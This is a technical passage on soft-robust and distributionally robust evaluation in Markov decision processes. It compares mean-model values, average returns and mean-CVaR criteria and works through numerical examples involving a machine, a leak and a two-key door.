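| Mean, second draw | 0.267 | −46,600 | 1,262 | 534 |
| Worst | 0.1 | −80,000 | 410 | 200 |

Soft-robust evaluation picks the intermediate career under either draw, as intended, but so does exact robust evaluation, since 410 is more than 200. Teaching is the better choice only if the probability of success is below about 3 per cent, and the set contains no probability that low. The example illustrates the caution of the mean model well enough, but it does not support the complaint that an agent guarding against the worst case must settle for teaching.

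Equal weights, which Mankowitz and colleagues use, avoid the randomness but make the result depend on which models are listed. If the owner of the machine adds p = 0.9 to the list, the mean probability rises from 0.75 to 0.8 and V_M from 3.08 to 3.57, though the owner has learned nothing new. The robust value stays at 1.82 because the new model is not the worst. Equal weights make more sense when the models represent actual machines. Mankowitz and colleagues describe a factory in which each robot behaves slightly differently because of wear and calibration errors, and suggest learning a separate transition model from each robot's data. Equal weights are then a natural choice for evaluating a policy that will run on a robot picked at random.

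Weights can also come from a Bayesian posterior, as in the work of Lobo and colleagues. The mean model is then the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. For the machine that survived eight steps, V_M is therefore the earlier Bayesian estimate, 5.26. With the same prior, a machine that survived 899 of 998 steps has the same posterior mean and hence the same V_M, despite the much larger sample. The mean model alone therefore does not lower the score when data are scarce. By contrast, the robust value with 95 per cent posterior sets is 2.82 after eight steps and about 4.9 after 998.

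An evaluator who does not trust any single choice of weights can let an adversary choose them from a set. Grand-Clément calls this a distributionally robust Markov decision process and credits the original analysis to Xu and Mannor. When the model changes at every step and the weights for different states are independent, only the mean models matter, so the problem reduces to ordinary robust evaluation over the set of possible mean models. For example, if the weight on the bad machine lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the mean survival probability lies between 0.65 and 0.85, and the worst value is 2.41. The worst value is V_M if the weight is fixed at 0.5 and V_R if it can range from 0 to 1.

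### Long-run average reward and the policy gradient

Derman and colleagues work mainly with the average reward per step rather than the discounted return. Their equation, which they call the soft-robust Poisson equation, is

g + V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here g and V(s) have the same meaning as in the robust version. Derman and colleagues derive the equation by writing the corresponding equation for each model and taking the weighted average. The last term of that average contains the product of each model's transition probabilities and its own values. To split this product into p̄ and an averaged V, they treat every visit to a state as a visit to a new state with its own independent draw, so the derivation assumes that the model is redrawn at every visit.

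The equation also requires that the long-run average not depend on the starting state. Derman and colleagues assume that under every model and policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. They prove that the mean model also has both properties. If the agent gets from one state to another in n steps with probability q under a model with weight w₀, it does so under the mean model with probability at least w₀ⁿq, which is still positive.

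The original machine violates the assumption because it never leaves the stopped state, but the version with mechanics satisfies it. Its two possible values of p, 0.5 and 0.9, have equal weight, so their mean is 0.7. As before, setting V(stopped) = 0 gives V(running) = 2g. The equation for the running state is now g + 2g = 1 + 0.7 × 2g, so g = 0.625. The worst-case long-run average, the criterion that *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies, is 0.5 for this machine.

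Evaluation matters to Derman and colleagues because they use it to improve the policy. If the policy depends on adjustable parameters, its policy gradient is the derivative of g with respect to them, and a small step along the gradient raises g. They prove that

∇g = Σₛ d̄(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a),

where d̄(s) is the long-run share of time that the mean model spends in state s, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

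A change of policy also changes how often the agent visits each state, yet the formula has no term for the derivative of d̄. To see why, differentiate V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) and solve for ∇g:

∇g = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) + Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s).

We average both sides over states, weighting each state by its share in d̄. These shares stay the same after one more step, so the average of ∇V over next states equals its average over current states. The last two terms cancel and leave the formula.

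Suppose the owner can also run the machine gently, which earns 0.8 per step instead of 1 but keeps it running with a known probability of 0.9. Under a policy that never runs it gently, V(running) is 1.25, and the gentle action's Q exceeds the normal one's by (0.8 + 0.9 × 1.25) − (1 + 0.7 × 1.25) = 0.05. The machine runs 0.625 of the time, so the derivative of g with respect to the probability of gentle running is 0.625 × 0.05, or about 0.031. Gentle running is therefore slightly better in the mean model. If p is 0.5, it is better by 0.2, and if p is 0.9, it only reduces the reward by 0.2 per step. The mean model thus leads the owner to accept a loss if the machine is good in exchange for some protection if it is bad.

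### Entropy-regularised operators

Mankowitz and colleagues add a second ingredient, a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. This encourages exploration and helps to stop the agent from settling too early on a poor policy. The size of the penalty depends on a number τ, the temperature. For a fixed policy, the robust operator turns a guess V into

(T_R V)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − τ log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + γ min over p in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

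and the soft-robust operator turns it into

(T_S V)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − τ log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + γ Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The average of the logarithm over the policy's actions is the relative entropy of the policy from the reference. If the reference assigns probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to two actions and the policy assigns 0.5 to each, the penalty is 0.51τ per visit, whichever transition model is true.

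Both operators are contractions with factor γ. The penalty depends on the policy but not on the guessed values, so it cancels along with the reward when we subtract the updates of two guesses. This leaves the same comparison of next-state values as before, with a minimum for one operator and an average for the other. The machine has only one action, so the penalty is zero and the two operators again lead to 1.82 and 3.08.

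Mankowitz and colleagues also bound the error when the agent searches for a good policy by taking the best action probabilities at each update. After N updates from an initial guess V₀, the value of the resulting policy falls short of the optimal value V* by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)² + 2γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ) × ‖V* − V₀‖,

where ‖V* − V₀‖ is the largest difference in any state and ε is the largest error in a single update, for example because a neural network can only approximate the new values. More updates remove the second term but not the first. With γ = 0.9 the first term is 180ε, so errors of 0.01 per update could cost up to 1.8. The same bound holds for both operators, but V* has a different meaning in each. It is the best achievable worst-case value for the robust operator and the best value in the mean model for the soft-robust one, so the bound does not measure the loss under the true model.

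The word "soft" has a different meaning in soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for choosing its actions more randomly. Apart from a constant, this bonus is the penalty above with a uniform reference policy. It softens the policy but does not change the transition model. *DR-SAC* (2025) combines a soft value function of this kind with the worst case over all transition models within a certain relative entropy of the nominal one, so it is soft only about the policy. The operator T_S is soft about both the policy and the model, but when τ = 0 it is soft only about the model.

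### What the mean-model value guarantees

Repeated updates always converge to V_M, the policy's expected return in the average model p̄. If the process draws a fresh model from the weights at each visit to a state, V_M is also the true expected return. But V_M is not a lower bound for someone who buys one machine and keeps it, since half of these buyers get a machine worth 1.82, less than the V_M of 3.08. V_M also doesn't measure risk, since a machine known to have p = 0.75 would have the same V_M.

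A general bound does limit how far V_M can be from the value V_p in any one model p. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let d be the largest total-variation distance between p and p̄ at any state and action. This distance is half the L1 distance, or the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other. Call the largest difference between V_M and V_p in any state D. When we subtract the two Bellman equations, the rewards cancel and two sources of error remain:

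- The models send up to d of the probability to different next states. Values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so this contributes at most γdR/(1 − γ).
- The next states themselves have different values in the two models, which contributes at most γD.

So D ≤ γdR/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γRd / (1 − γ)².

For the machine, R = 1 and d = 0.25, because both possible values of p are 0.25 away from the mean. The bound is therefore 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 22.5. This gives no information, because the value function always lies between 0 and 10.

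The bound is so weak because it lets the models drift apart by another d at every step, which after four steps already adds up to all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap instead. At least a share 1 − d of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the two models still agree on at least (1 − d)ᵗ of the probability. This gives

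D ≤ R / (1 − γ) − R / (1 − γ(1 − d)).

For the machine, the new bound is 10 − 3.08 = 6.92, which is exactly the difference between V_M and the value at p = 1. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds in general, using a two-state example of the same form as the machine. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that sharper analysis cannot improve bounds of this type. This is true of Lobel and Parr's bound, but they show that the older one is loose, especially when γ is close to 1.

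Even the best general bound helps little here, since it only guarantees a value of at least 3.08 − 6.92 = −3.84. It becomes useful when the models are close together. If p were either 0.74 or 0.76, d would be 0.01, the older bound would be 0.9 and the newer one 0.83, so the true value would be at least 3.08 − 0.83 = 2.25. Robust evaluation of the same two models gives the exact minimum, 2.99.

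## Averaging transition models and averaging returns

Someone who buys a machine without knowing its quality, and keeps it, can expect a return of 5.91, halfway between 1.82 and 10. This is the average return,

V_A(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ is the policy's ordinary value function in model pᵢ. The mean-model value V_M, which averages the models before evaluating the policy, is only 3.08.

Derman and colleagues define their objective as an average of returns, but they solve the equation of the mean model. One step in their proof that the two agree changes the problem.

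### How the proof changes the problem

The proof concerns the long-run average reward, but the same argument applies to discounted returns. Averaging the models' separate Bellman equations gives

V_A(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ].

The last term is the average of a product. The mean-model equation has a product of averages, p̄(s′ | s, a) V_A(s′), in its place, and this substitution is valid if the two factors are uncorrelated. Derman and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities of different states are drawn independently, and argue that pᵢ(s′ | s, a) depends on the draw for s and Vᵢ(s′) on the draw for s′.

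But Vᵢ(s′) also depends on the draws for the states a run can reach from s′. If the run can return to s, the draw for s affects both factors. This is why they treat each visit to a state as a new "dummy" state with its own draw. The objective was an average of the rewards earned in separate models, but with a new draw at each visit, no run stays in one model.

Repeated visits are unavoidable here, because the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other means that it keeps returning to every state forever.

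For the machine, the average of the product pV is (0.5 × 1.82 + 1 × 10)/2 = 5.45, while the product of the averages is 0.75 × 5.91 = 4.43. Only the average of the product satisfies the averaged equation, since 1 + 0.9 × 5.45 = 5.91.

The survival probabilities show the same difference. The chance that the machine is still running after one step is 0.75 in both cases. After ten steps, the chance is just over 0.5 if p is fixed, because the good machines never stop. If p is redrawn at every step, the chance is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

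Many real systems fall between these two cases. Suppose a batch of raw material determines p, and at each step there is a 10 per cent chance that a new batch replaces the old one. Adding the current batch to the state gives an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the machine's average value at the start is 4.79. The mean model is therefore a poor approximation even when the true model changes about every ten steps. For a rectangular set and a memoryless policy, the robust value is the same whether the model is fixed or changing, so it does not have this problem.

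### Errors in both directions

The mean model undervalues the machine, but it can also make a situation look better than it is. Suppose a leak costs 1 per step until it stops by itself, and the probability that it continues is 0.5 or 1. This is the machine example with a reward of −1, so V_A is −5.91 and V_M is −3.08.

These errors can change decisions. Suppose the owner can accept a sure total return instead of the machine:

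| Sure return | Robust value (1.82) | Mean-model value (3.08) | Average return (5.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Take the sure return | Take the machine | Take the machine |
| 4 | Take the sure return | Take the sure return | Take the machine |

With a sure return of 4, an owner who relies on V_M gives up 1.91 on average. If repairing the leak costs 4, the same owner doesn't repair it and again loses 1.91 on average.

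Lobo and colleagues call fixed uncertainty "static" and redrawn uncertainty "dynamic", and argue that the static version is less conservative because an agent can exploit what it learns about the model. The static version is less conservative in the machine example, even though the only policy there cannot use anything the agent learns, but in the leak example the static value is lower than the dynamic value.

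One can calculate the exact difference between V_A and V_M. In the matrix notation used earlier, define

C = Σᵢ wᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄)Vᵢ.

The averaged Bellman equation is then V_A = R + γL̄V_A + γC. This is the mean-model equation with an extra reward of γC, so

V_A − V_M = γ(I − γL̄)⁻¹C.

The entry of C for a state adds up the covariances between each next state's probability and its value. It is positive if the models that make a next state more likely also tend to give it a higher value. A good machine is more likely to keep running and has a higher value when it does, so C is 1.02. Multiplying this by 0.9 and by the mean model's 3.08 expected discounted visits to the running state gives the difference of 2.83. For the leak, C is −1.02.

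### Long-run average reward

The equality also fails for the long-run average reward, the criterion in Derman and colleagues' proof. Suppose a process moves between two states, a and b. At each step, it leaves a with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and it leaves b with probability 0.5. It spends 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.833 of its time in a under the first model and 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.357 under the second, for an average of 0.595. In the mean model, it leaves each state with probability 0.5 and spends half its time in a.

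This example satisfies all of Derman and colleagues' assumptions about the models and weights, but for a fixed model it contradicts their statement that the average of the models' long-run state shares equals the mean model's shares. If the reward is 1 per step in state a and 0 in state b, the average reward is 0.595, not 0.5.

The timing of the redraws also matters. Suppose the process draws a new probability each time it enters a from b and keeps it until it leaves a. The average stay in a is then (10 + 1.11)/2 = 5.56 steps and the average stay in b is 2 steps, so the process spends 0.735 of its time in a. This is more than under either a fixed model or one redrawn at every step. "Redrawn at each visit" therefore has to mean redrawn at every step, including steps when the process stays in the same state.

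The mean model's policy gradient can even have the wrong sign. In the earlier example of running the repairable machine gently, the mean model gave a derivative of +0.031. For a fixed p, the derivative is the share of time spent running times the advantage of gentle running, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the bad machine and 0.833 × (−0.2) = −0.167 for the good one. These average to −0.033, so a small step along the mean-model gradient lowers the average return.

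A large step would not help either. Always running gently earns 0.667 per step with either machine, and never running gently earns the same on average across the two. But in the mean model, switching from never to always running gently appears to raise the reward from 0.625 to 0.667.

### Links between states

Even if no state repeats, V_A and V_M can differ when states share an unknown probability. In the earlier two-state example, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability p, and state 2 pays 1 with probability 1 − p. The return is 0.16 whether p is 0.2 or 0.8, so the average return is 0.16. The mean model has p = 0.5 in both states and a value of 0.25. State 2 is less valuable in the model where it is more likely to be reached, so the covariance is negative.

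Repeated visits are a special case of this problem. One can always give each state a separate copy for each time step, so that no copy is visited twice. But if the model is fixed, all copies of a state have the same transition probabilities, so adding the copies causes an error only if they are treated as independent.

Both problems arise in Derman and colleagues' experiment with a cart that balances a pole. The pole's length affects the motion in every state and stays fixed during a run. They train the soft-robust agent on transition probabilities averaged over pole lengths, then test it separately at each length. The agent is therefore trained as if the length could change at every step, but tested on poles of fixed length.

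### When the two values agree

V_A equals V_M for a fixed model if no run visits a state twice and the draws for different states are independent. This can be shown by working backward from the last states. The value of a next state s′ depends only on the draws for s′ and later states, which don't include s. The draw for s is therefore independent of Vᵢ(s′), so the average of their product equals the product of their averages, as the proof requires.

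If the process instead draws a new model at every step, independently for each state, V_M is the expected return even when states repeat. If only the rewards are uncertain, one can replace them with their averages, because the return is linear in the rewards. The return is also linear in the transition probabilities if they affect only one decision. This is the case in Derman and colleagues' choice between a startup and teaching, so the two criteria give the same value in that example.

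These conditions come from work on distributionally robust decision processes, where an adversary chooses the model weights from a set. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) describes this set by nested regions with different confidence levels. For example, an engineer may be certain that p is at least 0.5 and 90 per cent confident that it is at least 0.7. The adversary then puts a weight of 0.1 on p = 0.5 and 0.9 on p = 0.7. The mean of p is 0.68, which gives a value of 2.58. Using only the outer region would give 1.82.

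According to Lobo and colleagues, Xu and Mannor's reduction of this criterion to an ordinary robust problem assumes that a run visits each state only once. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, make the same assumption for problems with a fixed number of steps by assigning each state to a single stage, and they also require independence between states. Under these conditions, a lemma by Xu and Mannor shows that only the mean model matters, even for policies with memory.

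Yu and Xu extend the method to sets of weights with constraints on the variance and other statistics. If only the mean matters, knowing the variance does not help once the mean is known, but it does help when the model is fixed. For example, suppose the machine's p lies between 0.5 and 1 and has a mean of 0.75. V_A is 3.08 if p is certain to be 0.75, but 5.91 if all the weight is on the two extremes.

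Yu and Xu use "stationary model" in two senses. They first define it as a model whose parameters are chosen once and then stay fixed, which they call attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve. For problems with infinitely many steps, they use the same term for a model whose parameters are redrawn independently from the same distribution at every visit. Derman and colleagues use the second sense, which they attribute to the 2012 journal version of *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

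Yu and Xu remark that the value of the non-stationary model is a lower bound for the value of the stationary one. This is correct if "stationary" means that the adversary must use the same distribution at every visit, since restricting the adversary can only raise the minimum, but not if it means that the process draws p once and keeps it. For the leak with known weights, the adversary has no choice to make, and the non-stationary model, which redraws p, has a value of −3.08, higher than the −5.91 obtained when p is fixed.

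### The size of the gap

Lobo and colleagues bound the gap using occupancy frequencies, which are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. Let ε₁ be the largest L1 distance between the occupancy frequencies of any two models under the policy, and let r_max be the largest absolute reward. For the plain average of returns, their bound is

|V_M − V_A| ≤ γ r_max ε₁ / (1 − γ).

The occupancy frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. For p = 0.5, they are 1.82 for the running state and 8.18 for the stopped state. For p = 1, they are 10 and 0. The distance ε₁ is therefore 16.36, and the bound is 9 × 16.36 = 147. This bound is uninformative, because no return from this machine exceeds 10, and the true gap is 2.83.

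The bound is smaller when the models are close, but it remains loose. If p is 0.74 or 0.76, the bound is 3.07 and the true gap is 0.002. For small differences between models, the bound shrinks in proportion to the difference, while the gap shrinks with the square of the difference. The bound is most useful for identifying a case where the gap is zero. If all the models give the same occupancy frequencies, ε₁ is 0 and the two values are equal.

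The gap also shrinks as data accumulate. For the machine that survived eight steps, the earlier Bayesian posterior gives V_M = 5.26 and V_A = 6.08, and the value has a standard deviation of 2.09. For the machine that survived 899 of 998 steps, V_M is again 5.26, but V_A is only about 0.01 higher and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Mannor and colleagues similarly found that bias, which comes from the same nonlinearity, is typically small next to the standard deviation. V_M therefore approximates V_A well when there is plenty of data on every transition. However, soft-robust methods are intended for scarce data, where the difference can be large.

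### Post-decision surprise

When someone uses evaluations to choose between policies, Lobo and colleagues define the post-decision surprise as the chosen policy's true return minus its predicted return. If the surprise is negative on average, the method is subject to the "optimizer's curse", usually because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high.

They prove that choosing the policy with the highest V_A produces no surprise on average. Given the data, V_A is the posterior expectation of the true return for every policy, including the one with the highest V_A, so the true return equals the prediction on average. Putting extra weight on the worst models lowers the prediction, so the average surprise is then zero or positive.

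The mean model has no such guarantee. Suppose an owner faces two decisions, one between the machine and a sure return of 4, and one between the leak and a repair that costs 4. The mean model undervalues the machine by 2.83 and overvalues the leak by the same amount, so its errors average to zero before the owner chooses. An owner who follows V_M takes the sure return and keeps the leak. The sure return causes no surprise, but the leak costs 2.83 more than predicted, so the average surprise over the two decisions is −1.42. An owner who follows V_A takes the machine and repairs the leak, and the average surprise is zero.

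Lobo and colleagues tested this on small random decision processes with five states and three actions. They drew the true transition probabilities from a uniform prior and gave each method 100 observed transitions. Using the observed frequencies as the model led to large negative surprises on average. The mean model reduced them slightly, and V_A eliminated them.

The test matches the theorem's assumptions, because the true models came from the same prior that the evaluation used. If the prior is too optimistic, V_A is too, and the disappointment returns. The theorem also holds only on average over many datasets and true models, so a particular owner can still buy a bad machine.

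### Evaluating and choosing policies

Evaluating a fixed policy by its average return is straightforward. Each model has its own linear system, so

V_A = Σᵢ wᵢ(I − γLᵢ)⁻¹R.

With 100 models, this takes about 100 times as long as evaluating the policy in the mean model. The work is easy to split between computers, since the models do not interact.

Finding the policy with the highest average return is much harder. Lobo and colleagues use a theorem by Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch to show that it is NP-hard. In a single model, one can improve a policy state by state, because the best action depends only on the values of the next states. With several models, the policy must choose the same action in a state whichever model is true, although different actions may be best in different models. The right compromise depends on how often the policy reaches that state in each model, which depends on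 the actions chosen elsewhere.

Suppose a locked door opens with one of two keys, each equally likely to be the right one. The agent tries one key per step and earns a reward of 1 when the door opens, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Policy | Average return | Mean-model value |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the same key | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Pick a key at random each time | 0.91 | 0.91 |
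| Try one key, then the other | 0.95 | 0.91 |

In the mean model, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier outcomes. All three policies therefore have the same value in that model, although one of them fails to open the door half the time. Choosing actions at random beats every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and a policy with memory does better still.

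Both patterns occur more generally. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch show that the best memoryless policy may have to randomise. According to Lobo and colleagues, work by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton shows that policies with memory can do better than memoryless ones in "multi-model" decision processes, where one policy has to serve several possible models.

Lobo and colleagues find the best deterministic memoryless policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each model has its own variables for the discounted frequency of every state and action. Another variable for each state and action is 1 if the policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Constraints allow a positive frequency only where this variable is 1, so the policy must be the same in all models.

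For their pest-control problem, with 51 states, 5 actions and 100 models, the method needs 255 yes-or-no variables and 25,500 frequencies. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale beyond small problems. It would also miss the random policy for the door, although they argue that deterministic policies are often preferable in practice. Choosing treatments at random outside a medical trial may be unethical, for example, and random choices make a policy harder to reproduce and diagnose.

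Choosing the best policy in the mean model takes less computation. If V_M is within D of V_A for every policy, the chosen policy's average return is at most 2D below the best, since V_M may be too high by D for the chosen policy and too low by D for the best one. In the door example, all policies have the same return in the mean model, so the chosen policy's average return could be 0.45 below the best.

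### Learning about a fixed model

Memory is useful when the model is fixed because past outcomes give the agent information about it. When one key fails, the agent knows that the other will work. If someone changed the lock at random before each attempt, a failure would reveal nothing about which key to try next, so memory would not help.

A Bayes-adaptive decision process makes this learning explicit by adding the current model weights to the state. After a transition from s to s′ under action a, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight wᵢ by pᵢ(s′ | s, a) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Let w′ be the new weights and p̄_w the mean model under the old ones. The average return then satisfies

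V(s, w) = Σₐ π(a | s, w) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p̄_w(s′ | s, a) V(s′, w′) ].

This is also a Bellman equation, but over a larger set of states. It correctly uses the mean model for each single step, because the next transition has the averaged probabilities. The ordinary mean-model equation is wrong because it keeps the original weights for all later steps.

The machine illustrates the difference. Every step that it survives makes it more likely to be a good one:

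| Steps survived | Weight on p = 1 | Probability of surviving the next step | Average return from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 7.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 8.36 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 9.09 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 9.75 |

The first two rows satisfy the equation, since 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 7.27 = 5.91. In the mean model, the survival probability instead stays at 0.75 forever, which gives 3.08.

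This larger equation is unnecessary for a fixed memoryless policy, because the separate linear systems give the same answer. It becomes useful when the agent can act on what it has learned. The best action then depends on both the immediate reward and the value of the information gained. Exact solutions are usually feasible only for small problems, because different histories lead to different weights and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

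A memoryless policy can still capture some of the benefit, because the current state may be evidence about the model. Lobo and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing doses of chemotherapy. The patient's current state partly reveals how well they respond to treatment, so a policy that looks only at that state can still adapt the dose. The average return includes the gain from adapting, but the return under the mean model does not, because that model treats the patient's response as something that changes from one step to the next.

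## Soft-robust evaluation by a mix of average and worst returns

Half of the machine's buyers get a return of 10 and the other half get 1.82, so none of them gets the average of 5.91. A buyer who cannot tolerate a low return may want a score that gives the bad outcome extra weight but, unlike the robust value, still counts the good one.

Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown proposed a compromise of this kind for optimisation in general in *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2010). Their method lets the guarantee vary smoothly across the uncertainty set, whereas a standard robust method gives a single guarantee for the whole set. For the machine, it might guarantee a return of 5 if p is at least 0.9, but only 1.8 if p is at least 0.5. They show that this approach is closely connected to convex risk measures, rules for scoring uncertain payoffs that never penalise diversification.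 Lobo and colleagues apply one such rule, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), to a policy's returns in the separate models.

### The percentile criterion

CVaR is a response to the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied for Markov decision processes. This criterion is the highest return that the policy reaches with a chosen probability α under the model weights:

percentile value = the largest y for which the models with Vᵢ ≥ y have a total weight of at least α.

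For the machine that survived eight steps, the earlier posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that p is above 0.717, so the percentile value is 2.82. This equals the robust value for the 95 per cent Bayesian set, because a higher p always means a higher return. When many probabilities are uncertain, the robust value of such a set can be much lower than the percentile value, because it is the return under the worst model in the set, which may be worse than most of the models outside it.

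Lobo and colleagues object that the percentile criterion ignores both the average return and the returns below the percentile. If only 4 per cent of machines are bad, the percentile value at α = 0.95 is 10, and it would still be 10 if each bad machine cost its owner a million. A small change in α can also change the value sharply. If half of the machines are bad, the value is 10 at α = 0.5 and 1.82 at any higher α. Benyamine and colleagues list finding the best policy under this criterion as NP-hard for both fixed and redrawn models.

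### CVaR and the mean-CVaR value

CVaR is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the models, measured by weight. With 4 per cent bad machines and α = 0.95, the worst 5 per cent consists of all the bad machines and some of the good ones, so

CVaR = (0.04 × 1.82 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 3.45.

If the bad machines always stopped after one step, CVaR would fall to 2.80, while the percentile value would stay at 10. CVaR is never above the percentile value, because it averages returns at or below that value.

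A second formula for CVaR is useful in computation:

CVaR = max over b of [ b − Σᵢ wᵢ max(b − Vᵢ, 0) / (1 − α) ].

Here b is a threshold, and the formula subtracts a penalty for each model whose return is below it. Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the total penalty by that amount times the total weight of the models below b, divided by 1 − α. The formula's value therefore increases with b until those models have a total weight of 1 − α. At that point b is the percentile value, and the formula gives the average of the returns below it.

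Lobo and colleagues combine CVaR with the average return:

mean-CVaR value = (1 − λ)V_A + λ CVaR.

The parameter α determines which models count as bad, and λ determines how much extra attention they get. Both lie between 0 and 1. With equal weights on p = 0.5 and p = 1, the machine's values are:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.91 | 5.23 | 3.86 |
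| λ = 1 | 5.91 | 4.55 | 1.82 |

Setting either λ or α to 0 gives the average return. To reach the worst case, λ must be 1 and α must be high enough that only the worst model counts. If λ is below 1, the average always affects the result, so with λ = 0.5, no choice of α brings the machine's value below 3.86.

For a fixed policy and a finite list of models, the mean-CVaR value is easy to compute exactly by solving the Bellman equation in each model, sorting the returns and averaging. But searching for a good policy is NP-hard, because maximizing the average return is a special case and is already NP-hard.

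### A worst case over model weights

The mean-CVaR value is also the average return under the least favourable weights in a certain set, which relates it to robust evaluation.

CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary can produce by replacing the weights w with new weights η that add up to 1, where no ηᵢ may exceed wᵢ/(1 − α). The adversary gives the worst model as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. This happens after exactly the worst 1 − α of the models, so the result is the average return over that fraction.

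The mean-CVaR value combines the two sets of weights, giving model i a total weight of

ξᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ + ληᵢ.

Since ηᵢ lies between 0 and wᵢ/(1 − α), ξᵢ satisfies

(1 − λ)wᵢ ≤ ξᵢ ≤ wᵢ (1 − α + λα) / (1 − α).

Conversely, any weights ξ that add up to 1 and respect these limits come from some permitted η, which one finds by solving the previous equation for ηᵢ. So

mean-CVaR value = min over ξ of Σᵢ ξᵢVᵢ,

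where ξ ranges over this reweighting set. Every model keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its original weight, and none can grow beyond a fixed multiple of it.

With λ = α = 0.5, each of the machine's two weights can range from 0.25 to 0.75. The adversary puts 0.75 on the bad machine, so the value is 0.75 × 1.82 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.86, as in the table.

An owner with these settings would prefer a sure return of 4 to the machine, as would an owner who uses the mean-model value. The leak's mean-CVaR value is −7.95, so a repair that costs 4 is worth paying for under this score, though not under the mean-model value. Unlike the mean-model value, the mean-CVaR value is never above the average return.

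### Why CVaR has no Bellman equation over the states

Suppose a run starts in a state with zero reward and moves with equal probability to one of two machines. Each machine is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the other, and stays that way. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, each machine's value is 1.82, so a Bellman equation would give the start state a value of 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64.

The exact value is higher because both machines are bad only a quarter of the time. Of the worst half of cases, half have two bad machines and half have one good and one bad. The two machines' values average 1.82 when both are bad and 5.91 when only one is, so the start state is worth 0.9 × (1.82 + 5.91)/2 = 3.48. The Bellman equation does not capture the benefit of diversification because it is applied to each machine separately before the results are combined.

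Benyamine and colleagues use this kind of argument to rule out CVaR and most other criteria. They consider all criteria that depend only on the distribution of returns across models and never fall when every return rises, and they assume that the transition probabilities of different states are independent. If the model is fixed, only the lowest and highest returns always satisfy a Bellman equation over the states. The average also does if the model is redrawn. Benyamine and colleagues say this explains why no new criterion compatible with such an equation has emerged since robust decision processes, despite much interest in percentiles and CVaR.

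The result does not rule out adding information to the state, as the Bayes-adaptive process does, or improving a policy by gradient steps without a Bellman equation. One can also apply a risk measure at each state, which restores the equation but makes the criterion harder to interpret.

### The rectangular approximation

To find policies for larger problems, Lobo and colleagues replace the mean-CVaR value with the robust value for a specially built rectangular set.

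They begin by moving the average inside the model. Instead of averaging the returns with weights ξ, they average the transition probabilities and evaluate the policy in the result:

min over ξ of the policy's value in the model Σᵢ ξᵢpᵢ.

For the machine, the least favourable weights give a survival probability of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 and a value of 1/(1 − 0.5625) = 2.29, compared with the exact 3.86. This calculation treats a fixed model as if it were redrawn, which is also the difference between V_M and V_A, so it can raise the value as well as lower it. For the leak, the least favourable mean probability is 0.875, which gives −4.71, well above the exact −7.95. Lobo and colleagues' bound on the size of the error covers errors in both directions.

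The averaged models usually form a non-rectangular set, because the same weights ξ apply in every state. The next step makes the set rectangular by letting the adversary choose different weights in each state. This can lower the value but never raise it, because the new set contains the old one. The value stays the same if the models rank in the same order at every state and action, since the same weights are then worst everywhere. It also stays the same for the machine and the leak, which have only one uncertain state each.

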